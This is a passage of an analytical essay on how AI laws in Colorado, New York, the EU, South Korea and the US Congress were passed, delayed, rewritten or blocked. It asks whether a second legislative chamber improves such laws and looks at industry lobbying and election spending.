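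A House committee heard the bill on the evening of Saturday 4 May. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB24-205* (2024) lists 17 witnesses. One supported the bill, one was neutral, four opposed it and eleven asked for amendments, including the governor's technology office, the industry group TechNet, the state chamber of commerce, bankers, hospitals and the American Civil Liberties Union. The witnesses shared about an hour of testimony time. The committee then adopted two amendments and approved the bill by 7 to 4, less than two hours after the sponsors began presenting it.

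Members of the second chamber, the House, therefore knew that many of the people the bill would affect thought it needed work. The House adopted six amendments in five days, while the Senate had adopted three in 23 days. The House also rejected another amendment on the floor by 21 to 43. Senators accepted the House's changes unanimously and passed the amended bill by 28 to 7, so some of its earlier opponents now supported it.

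In AFSA's *SB24-205 Industry Letter to Gov. Jared Polis* (2024), dated 24 May, trade associations complained that "the overwhelming majority of our concerns remain unaddressed". Governor Jared Polis had already signed the bill, but "with reservations", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024). He told legislators that it created a "complex compliance regime" and urged them to improve it significantly before it took effect, as Pluribus News' *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill* reported.

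Legislators also seem to have had doubts. On the day they passed the Act, the Senate approved a bill to set up a 26-member task force on the impact of AI (bill dates from Plural Policy's *Artificial Intelligence & Biometric Technologies*, 2024). In June, Polis, Rodriguez and the attorney general, Phil Weiser, publicly promised to revise the law. They wanted to narrow its definition of AI systems and have the attorney general investigate complaints afterwards instead of making every company file disclosures in advance.

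The earlier fault-finding example assumed that a chamber corrects every fault it finds. In Colorado, members of the second chamber heard about the problems but had four days left and no agreed replacement text. They could also fix the law later, which looked safe because it would not take effect until February 2026. The long wait made sense for companies that had to prepare, but it also gave opponents two more legislative sessions to change the law.

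### Two years of attempts to change it

Rodriguez chaired the task force and then introduced a bill to relax some of the strictest rules. Businesses and consumer groups couldn't agree on it, and he killed it on 5 May 2025, two days before the session ended. That afternoon, Polis, Weiser, the mayor of Denver and members of Congress wrote to legislators asking them to delay the law until 2027.

The Sum & Substance's *Late-night legislative drama attempts to extend deadline for implementation of artificial-intelligence regulations* (2025) describes the next night's debate in the House. At about 10:30 pm, Representative William Lindstedt tried to add the delay to an unrelated bill on the attorney general's handling of requests for evidence. He said school districts, universities and businesses had all asked for more time. The House had to give preliminary approval by midnight. Titone talked for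 most of an hour, lost a vote, and then began another set of amendments. She was still discussing the third one when the bill died at midnight.

Titone had warned that companies would use any extra time to "try to repeal the law because there's a lot of profits". She had also shown how well existing law is protected, since the companies now needed a new Act to change it and a single determined member could delay that Act until time ran out. The attempt failed in the first chamber to consider it, so the Senate never had to decide.

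Polis called a special session that August. Legislators again failed to agree on the substance, according to Akin's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025), while Polis warned of high costs for the state, local governments and businesses. A House committee cut one of the rival bills down to a delay until October 2026 (Wilson, *Amended AI bill proposes to delay implementation of 2024 law*, 2025). The Senate's bill was also reduced to a delay, but it became law. It passed one chamber on 25 August and the other on 26 August, and moved the start from 1 February to 30 June 2026. Its title still refers to measures to "increase transparency for algorithmic systems", although it only changed the start date.

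Having two chambers didn't slow the passage of this delay. A postponement is the easiest thing for divided chambers to agree on, because neither has to give up its preferred version.

### The rewrite

Polis then brought together a working group of technology, business, labour and legal leaders, which published a proposal on 17 March 2026. Even its members said the text needed more work (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). Meanwhile xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to have the 2024 law declared unconstitutional, and the US Department of Justice joined the case on xAI's side. On 27 April a federal magistrate judge barred the state from enforcing the law (McDermott, *Colorado AI law in flux*, 2026). The order probably made consumer groups more willing to compromise, since they might otherwise have ended up with no law.

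Rodriguez's new bill appeared on 1 May. The Colorado Sun (2026) reported that it passed both chambers in less than two weeks with few changes, by 57 to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate. Polis signed it on 14 May 2026, almost two years after he signed the original, which no company had ever had to comply with.

Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* and ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* compare the two laws. With the Sun's account of the notices, they give this picture:

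| | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Which systems | Those that make major decisions or are a "substantial factor" in them | Those that "materially influence" such decisions |
| General duty | Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | None |
| Assessments | Risk programme and yearly impact assessment | None, but companies must keep records |
| What people learn | How the system helped to make the decision | That a company is using one |
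| Shared liability | Each company can owe the whole sum | Each pays according to its fault |
| Attorney general's rules | Optional | Compulsory |

Some of these changes affect technical quality. Compulsory rules should give companies clearer instructions, and dividing liability by fault settles who pays when one firm builds a system and another misuses it. But "materially influence" isn't obviously clearer than "substantial factor", and businesses are already arguing about what it means. The largest changes, to the general duty and the assessments, are changes of policy. A company would call them improvements, but a person refused a flat by an algorithm might disagree.

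Rodriguez said "everybody lost and everybody won". Kjersten Forseth of the state's AFL-CIO union federation, who had testified against the 2024 bill, called the new one a good first step. Representative Javier Mabrey said it did "nowhere near enough" but voted for it because he thought some regulation was better than none. He wants people to be able to bring their own lawsuits, and has promised to make legislators debate the law again.

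The working group did most of the scrutiny of the 2026 bill. Both chambers handled the bill quickly, as the House had in 2024, but this time legislators had a text that the main groups involved had already argued over. A legislature with one chamber could have set up the same working group. Colorado might have been better off setting one up in 2024, when the governor's office was asking a committee for changes on a Saturday night.

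The new law is due to start on 1 January 2027. Weiser's department published draft rules on 6 October 2026 and has said it will focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked for the duties under the rules to begin no earlier than twelve months after the final version, or at least for staged dates or a grace period. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May that xAI's case could delay the law's start, but on 20 November Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still gave the date as 1 January.

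### New York, Brussels and Brasília

New York, like Colorado, rewrote an AI law that both chambers had passed. Its Senate and Assembly passed the RAISE Act, which covers developers of the most powerful models, on the same day in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislative leaders had agreed to rewrite it, which they did early in 2026. The rewrite removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of serious harm, cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and moved the start date from 90 days after signing to January 2027.

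In both Colorado and New York, the governor got changes that the second chamber hadn't made. A governor has advantages over a reviewing house, because one person can bargain directly with the sponsors and has weeks after the session to read the bill. Governors are also easy for companies that lost in the legislature to lobby. The rewrites made both laws more workable for developers but also weaker.

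The EU's lawmaking resembles a two-chamber system because the elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the member governments, must agree on the same text. They took about three years to agree on the AI Act. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to take effect in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow weren't ready. Parliament and the Council agreed in 2026 to move the duties to December 2027 for most such systems and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

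More time on the original bill would have done little about the missing standards, because engineers on standards committees had to write them afterwards. The Act's drafters might have avoided the problem by having the rules start once the standards were ready instead of on a fixed date, but the two institutions negotiated for three years without adding such a clause.

Brazil's Senate passed its AI bill on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, which had not voted on it by the end of 2025. If the Chamber amends the bill, it has to go back to the Senate. No one can say how long the law would have lasted had it passed by then, which is a problem for any comparison of how long AI laws last.

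A second chamber can raise the share of laws that last without improving any of them. Suppose a single chamber would pass ten bills, four of which would later be repealed. Six of the ten laws, or 60 percent, last. If two of the four weak bills and one of the six strong ones run out of time in a second chamber, seven become law and five of those last. The survival rate rises to 71 percent, but the country has one fewer good law.

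### One chamber and frequent repairs

South Korea's AI law is the best comparison for Colorado's, because it also puts duties on companies whose AI affects important decisions. The National Assembly merged 19 bills into one and passed it by 260 votes to 1. The law took effect on schedule, 13 months later. But the government had promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, and the maximum fine is only 30 million won, about US$20,000.

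Emphasizing guidance over punishment in the first year is a softer kind of postponement. Sim (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례*, reported that this approach was drawing attention as a model for other countries. The praise came from Amazon's cloud business, which has to comply with such laws, so it is weak evidence that the approach protects anyone. The approach did let companies and officials find problems in a law already in force, which Colorado never managed.

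South Korea has been quick to amend its AI Basic Act. The first additions took effect on 21 July 2026, six months after the law itself. They require public bodies to consider AI products first when buying, and they provide support for people who struggle to use AI (Edaily, *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는*, 2026). At that point, industry was still asking how to tell whether a system counts as "high-impact". In October, Lee's *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과…데이터 연계·개방 의무화* (2026) reported that another amendment had passed. It requires state-funded projects to share the training data they create.

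Ahn (2026) reports in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* that members of the Assembly introduced nine more amending bills, with differing aims, between 22 June and 3 August 2026. One would let the state designate and control AI models that threaten national security, and another would make companies set limits in advance on what their AI agents may do. A third would add systems that assign work to employees to the high-impact category.

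Another of the bills would fix a drafting fault. The law requires labels on AI-generated material, and the bill would exempt pictures in which AI only corrected the colours or filled in a background. Such pictures are similar to the spell-checked email used earlier as an example of what a good definition should settle. A second chamber might have noticed the gap in 2024. The single chamber noticed it within months of the law taking effect, when companies were trying to obey it, but the correction is still only a bill.

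Seven of the nine bills had reached committee by early August, and Korean members introduce many bills that never pass, so the list is better evidence of demand for change than of actual change. The Assembly can also loosen the law as easily as repair it. A company that has built its systems around the current labelling rule might reasonably prefer a slower legislature.

### Laws that last because nobody can fix them

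None of the AI laws in force has had time to become badly outdated, so an older American law is a better example of what durability can mean for a technology law. Under the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, investigators could get emails stored for more than 180 days without a search warrant. This made some sense when storage was expensive and a message left on a company's computer for six months looked abandoned, but it stopped making sense once people kept years of correspondence online.

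In April 2016 the House of Representatives voted 419 to 0 to require a warrant. In the Senate committee, several senators wanted to add other surveillance measures, and the bill's sponsors withdrew it. The House passed the change again in 2017, and the Senate again didn't vote on it.

Measured only by years in force, the 180-day rule is one of the most durable technology provisions Congress has written. The two chambers couldn't agree to delete it, although almost nobody in the House was prepared to defend it. The rule has done less damage in practice than one might expect, because a federal appeals court ruled in 2010 that the government needs a warrant to obtain the contents of emails, and the large email providers have insisted on one since.

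## Who gained when the US Senate stopped AI bills

The Senate protected technology companies from new rules when it stopped the email bill, but its record on AI gives them less reason to favor having two chambers. In 2025 senators stopped a measure that the companies wanted and the House had passed. In 2026 senators failed to agree on rules that would have bound the companies, and the House had little to do with that failure.

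### A ban on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House passed President Trump's main tax and spending bill by 215 votes to 214. One clause would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, without setting federal rules to replace them. This clause was the top priority of large technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). White House technology advisers also supported it.

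The House never held a separate floor vote on the ban. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said in June that she hadn't known the clause was in the bill and would have voted no if she had. The bill passed by one vote, so hers would have been enough to defeat it. Andrews reports in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that she and other members then said they would reject the final bill if it still contained the ban.

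The Republicans were using budget reconciliation, so they did not need the 60 votes that a separate bill to override state laws would have required. But a plain ban on those laws would probably have broken the rule against provisions that are not mainly about the budget.

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a funding condition. A state that wanted more money from a federal broadband programme would have to pause its AI laws. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on procedure, accepted this version, according to Inside Privacy.

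The new version was harder to understand and defend. Inside Privacy describes the condition as covering additional grants, but Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the committee, said it held the programme's whole $42 billion hostage. The clause could also matter to governors who had no strong opinion about AI but cared about rural internet access. Seventeen Republican governors opposed it, as did 40 state attorneys general. *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement from Cantwell's side of the Senate Commerce Committee, also lists the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress as opponents.

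### How the compromise collapsed

Four Republican senators had openly opposed the ban from the start of the Senate's debate. With all 47 members of the Democratic caucus, they had 51 votes to remove it. Cruz needed to win back only one of them, because an amendment fails on a tied vote.

Senator Ted Cruz negotiated with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a campaigner for children's online safety whose state had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians' voices from AI imitation. Their deal cut the proposed ban on state AI laws to five years and exempted laws on children's online safety and on people's images and likenesses. But the text still barred states from burdening the use of AI, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group, warned that this wording could lead to many lawsuits. A state might have spent years in court arguing that even an exempt child-safety law wasn't a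 burden.

Blackburn withdrew from the deal less than 24 hours after making it and joined Cantwell in proposing to delete the clause. On 1 July senators removed the ban by 99 to 1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it. Cruz voted to remove it, although he told the Senate that Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement". The margin exaggerates the opposition, because a day earlier one senator might have decided the result.

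Reconciliation let Republicans attempt the ban with a simple majority, but it also let opponents force a separate vote on it. When debate time on a reconciliation bill runs out, senators can keep offering amendments and must vote on them one after another, which took 27 hours this time. On an ordinary bill, the majority leader can usually prevent votes on amendments he doesn't want.

The Senate passed the rest of the bill by 51 to 50, and the House accepted the Senate's version two days later. Having two chambers gave people 40 days to find and contest a clause that at least one House member had missed. That supports the argument for having a second chamber check bills, although the senators were mostly responding to governors and campaigners rather than checking the wording. The companies lost, and states with AI laws kept the power to enforce them.

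### A bill that stopped in the House

In her speech on the ban, Blackburn said the Senate "has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology" and argued that the states had acted while Congress had not. One of her own bills had recently failed in the House of Representatives.

Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had sponsored the Kids Online Safety Act. It would have given online platforms a duty of care to protect children from harms such as eating disorders and compulsive use. The Senate passed it by 91 to 3 in July 2024. A House committee approved an amended version that September, but House leaders, who said they were worried about free speech, never brought it to a vote. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

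Microsoft and Snap supported the bill, while NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, opposed it. Civil liberties groups also opposed it because they thought platforms would remove lawful material as a precaution. The companies that disliked the bill got what they wanted from the House. It has no 60-vote rule, but its leaders could stop the bill by leaving it off the schedule.

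In the United States, either house can be the reviewing chamber, so whether a second chamber helps incumbents depends partly on which house a bill reaches last and who runs that house.

### Each version of preemption offers more

Republicans tried to add preemption of state AI laws to another bill in November 2025 (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025). That attempt also failed, and NOTUS attributed both defeats to bipartisan opposition.

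In December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. It also threatened some states with the loss of broadband money, much as Cruz's clause would have done. The department later joined xAI's case against Colorado. Supporters of preemption therefore got only part of what senators had refused them, because the order cannot cancel a state law and a later president can withdraw it.

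In June 2026 two House members, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would preempt state laws more narrowly and for less time than the 2025 ban, and would give the largest developers new duties. Senators were negotiating another version by September.

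| Proposal | Length | State laws it would have stopped | Federal duties for developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| House bill, May 2025 | 10 years | Most AI laws | None |
| Cruz's version, June 2025 | 10 years, for states taking broadband money | Most AI laws | None |
| Blackburn and Cruz's deal, June 2025 | 5 years | AI laws, except some on children, images and likeness | None |
| House draft, June 2026 | 3 years | Laws on developing models, but not on using them | Public safety plans, with fines of up to $1 million a day |
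| Senate talks, September 2026 | Still under negotiation | Laws on certain risks from models | Reasonable precautions and government tests |

Baker and Gilbert's model of gridlock predicts this pattern, in which advocates make more moderate offers because a second institution can refuse them. But between 2025 and 2026, AI also became more capable and less popular, and Obernolte was working with Democrats who wanted safety rules for their own sake. The Senate's refusal probably still explains some of the shift, since companies would have had little reason to accept federal duties in exchange for a ban if it had already become law in July 2025.

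The House draft also deals sensibly with the problem of drift by applying only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Unlike a threshold based on computing operations, this one would not become obsolete as computation gets cheaper. However, a small company with a dangerous model would not be covered.

A document from Trahan's office said that the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", but the bill doesn't distinguish federalizing them from preempting them. The bill would end California's rule that developers must publish summaries of their training data, which resembles the disclosure duty that Kidron couldn't get through the British Parliament.

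Preemption was still the main objection. Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the bill would turn the current floor under state laws into a federal ceiling. His group, like companies, was evidently putting pressure on legislators, and had already paid for advertisements in Trahan's home state of Massachusetts.

### The talks of September 2026

In September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and publicly warned that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Leaders of some of the largest AI companies called for slower development, and AI shares fell. Federal AI rules looked possible for a few weeks.

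John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was negotiating with Cruz and with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters report in Ya Libnan, describes the ideas under discussion. The commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test its products. The government could also try to block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge that in federal court. In exchange, states could no longer enforce their own laws on certain risks from AI models.

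Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable", a drafting problem that also made the bargain harder to strike. Suppose preemption is a gain of 3 for Republican senators and a loss of 3 for Democratic senators. If the duty of care is mild and gives the Democrats a gain of only 2, they refuse the package. If it is strict, giving the Democrats a gain of 5 and the Republicans a loss of 4, the Republicans refuse. A duty in between could satisfy both, but senators can't tell whether they have found one until they know how strict it is.

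Cantwell was in roughly this position, since she was outside the talks and opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak. She made her concerns public on 9 September, and Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, took them as a sign of difficulties ahead.

Republicans were not united either. According to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), their senators hardly discussed AI regulation at their weekly lunch on 15 September. John Barrasso, Thune's deputy, didn't expect a vote, partly because time was short and other bills had priority. Trump had called the alarm a "hoax", and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said companies could regulate themselves.

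Other bills were competing for attention. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Blumenthal wanted the Energy Department to test advanced models and pressed congressional leaders for a vote, as Solender reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). Two House members proposed requiring a kill switch in powerful models. Legislators had several plausible proposals, but no bill had enough support to reach the floor.

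The talks were at a standstill by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz and Klobuchar both said their committee would not act before the November election. Cruz said he was frustrated because, without agreement between the parties, any committee vote would have to wait until the weeks between the election and the new Congress.

### One objection

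On the same day, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act would have created an AI Safety Board with access to new models 45 days before their release. Cruz's objection was enough to stop it. He said the bill gave the board too much power and did nothing about state laws, and that there was no reason for haste.

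Defenders of careful review ought to take Cruz's first two reasons seriously. Unanimous consent skips the debate and amendments in which senators might have limited the board's powers, and Australia's under-16s law is an example of what quick passage can leave out. But Cruz had just confirmed that his own committee would do nothing before the election, so it was not about to provide a slower review.

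The point about state laws was more strategic. If developers had already been subject to federal checks under Warner's bill, Democrats would have had less reason to agree to preempt state laws later. By objecting, Cruz kept federal checks and preemption tied together. A company that wanted preemption would have approved, although lobbying reports can't show whether any company asked him to object.

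Warner promised to keep pushing his AI safety bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). He expected Congress to stay away until after the election on 3 November. The Senate had passed two of his other bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax authority, so senators could still agree on matters that fewer people cared about.

Also on 29 September, six companies signed a voluntary accord. This benefits them because they can leave it without breaking the law, but it can't override state laws. California's safety law stayed in force, and the laws in New York and Illinois were still due to start on 1 January 2027. Companies that feared a federal duty of care gained from the stalemate, but those that mainly wanted to get rid of state laws did not.

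### What the companies spent

Companies must report their federal lobbying costs every quarter, and Meta reported $5.9 million for July to September 2026, the most of any large technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). That was slightly more than OpenAI ($2.22 million) and Anthropic ($3.53 million) together spent in the first half of the year, according to Financial Times figures summarised in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending had risen steeply, while Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in earlier years, roughly $6.5 million and $5 million.

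Lobbying spending rose again as Congress discussed AI safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). The three had spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, around half of it in 2026.

Election spending was larger. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections if they act independently of candidates. The $79 million came from two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws, while Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger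 safeguards.

Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) reported that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run a venture capital firm that invests in AI, had each given Leading the Future $12.5 million by its January filing. By the election each had given $25 million. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit tied to the Public First network, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Anthropic barred the use of its money on elections, as Sledge noted in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), which argues for tighter limits on such money, counted more than $180 million in donations to groups of all kinds.

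The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act who was running for a seat in the House. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First about $15 million for him. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the nominee was still a supporter of regulation.

After that the networks became more cautious. Sledge found that only 5 percent of their direct spending up to late October had gone to contested races in the general election. Groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side with crypto or AI money had lost nine of the twelve competitive races decided by the next morning. Crypto companies supplied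 most of that money, so the count is weaker evidence about AI money.

### Two chambers or the Senate's own rules?

The earlier price example implies that having two chambers makes it harder for everyone, including companies, to pass a new law and easier to stop one. The table groups the main bills by what stopped them.

| Measure | What companies stood to get | How far it went | What stopped it |
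|---|---|---|---|
| Kids Online Safety Act, 2024 | New duties | Passed the Senate | House leaders held no vote |
| Ban on state AI laws, 2025 | Freedom from state rules | Passed the House | Senate vote to delete it |
| Great American AI Act, 2026 | New duties and some preemption | Introduced in the House | Too little support for a vote |
| Senate duty of care, 2026 | New duties and some preemption | Private talks | No deal between the parties |
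| Warner's bill, 2026 | New duties | Request on the Senate floor | One objection and no floor time |

Only the first two rows depend on having two chambers, because only those measures passed one house and failed in the other. Opponents of the state-law ban needed to win in just one house and chose the Senate, where a separate vote was possible. Opponents of the children's bill needed only the support of the House's leaders. Both cases fit the prediction, which also explains why companies did not gain consistently.

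If Congress had the same members but only a House, it would probably have enacted the ten-year ban in May 2025 and none of the new duties. A Congress with only the Senate would probably have rejected the ban and enacted the children's bill. The technology companies would therefore have done best with the House alone. This estimate is rough because members might vote differently if no other chamber could stop a bill. Some of the 91 senators who voted for the children's bill may have relied on the House to kill it, the habit that Norris complained about in Nebraska.

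Each of the 2026 failures happened inside a single house. The 60-vote rule partly explains the Senate's failure, because it meant Cruz and Thune needed Democratic votes. If a simple majority had been enough, the Republicans could have tried to pass preemption with a weaker duty of care. They might still have failed, because they agreed on so little about the subject themselves.

The unanimous consent rule only partly explains why Warner's bill stalled. Cruz's objection blocked quick passage, but Thune could still have given the bill most of a week of floor time and looked for 60 votes. The majority leader controls the Senate's schedule, as leaders do in many single-chamber legislatures. Senate Democrats used the same power in 2022, when they held no floor vote on a bill to stop the largest online platforms from favouring their own products. The Judiciary Committee had approved that bill by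 16 to 6, and the platforms had lobbied hard against it.

Spending is harder to fit to the price example. Lobbying reports cover subjects as different as export controls and data centres, and they list the parts of government that lobbyists contacted but not the cost of each, so nobody can work out separate prices for the House and the Senate. Still, Leading the Future wanted a new federal law, which the example treats as the expensive goal, and didn't get one despite raising a very large sum. Public First didn't get the new federal safeguards it wanted either.

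Unpopularity could explain Leading the Future's failure just as well as a theory of vetoes. On election day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, and legislators could see that.

### A new majority under the same rules

The November election gave the Democrats majorities in both houses. In a letter of 19 November, John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, said that the party could hold as many as 56 Senate seats and that the Senate was acting too slowly on AI (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He asked the two candidates for majority leader, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, for a plan, and suggested independent evaluation of AI models, a possible ban on AI systems that improve themselves, and a special Senate committee on AI.

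Van Hollen responded by proposing compulsory independent evaluation and liability for developers whose products cause harm (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). He also said that the 2022 bill on online platforms, which senators have since revived, deserved full consideration. By then, Senate Democrats were debating how to set up guardrails quickly in the next Congress (Associated Press, 2026, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*). Any bill, including Warner's, will lapse if it hasn't passed both houses when that Congress meets on 3 January 2027.

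One party will then control both houses, so disagreement between them should matter less than it did in 2024. But with 56 seats, the Democrats would still need four Republicans to end debate on an ordinary bill. They could abolish the 60-vote rule by a simple majority, as they did for most nominations in 2013, but Trump could veto the bill. To override him, they would need 67 senators, including 11 Republicans, and two-thirds of the House.

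The next two years should therefore make it easier to tell why AI bills fail. If the House passes an AI bill and 56 senators support it, the Senate's debate rule will stop it. If both houses pass a bill and Trump vetoes it, a one-chamber Congress would have faced the same veto.

Van Hollen also wants a joint committee of both houses, whereas Hickenlooper's special committee would belong to the Senate. A joint committee would save time because experts would testify once instead of twice. But it would give up the separate study that Rogers's argument for two similar chambers depends on.
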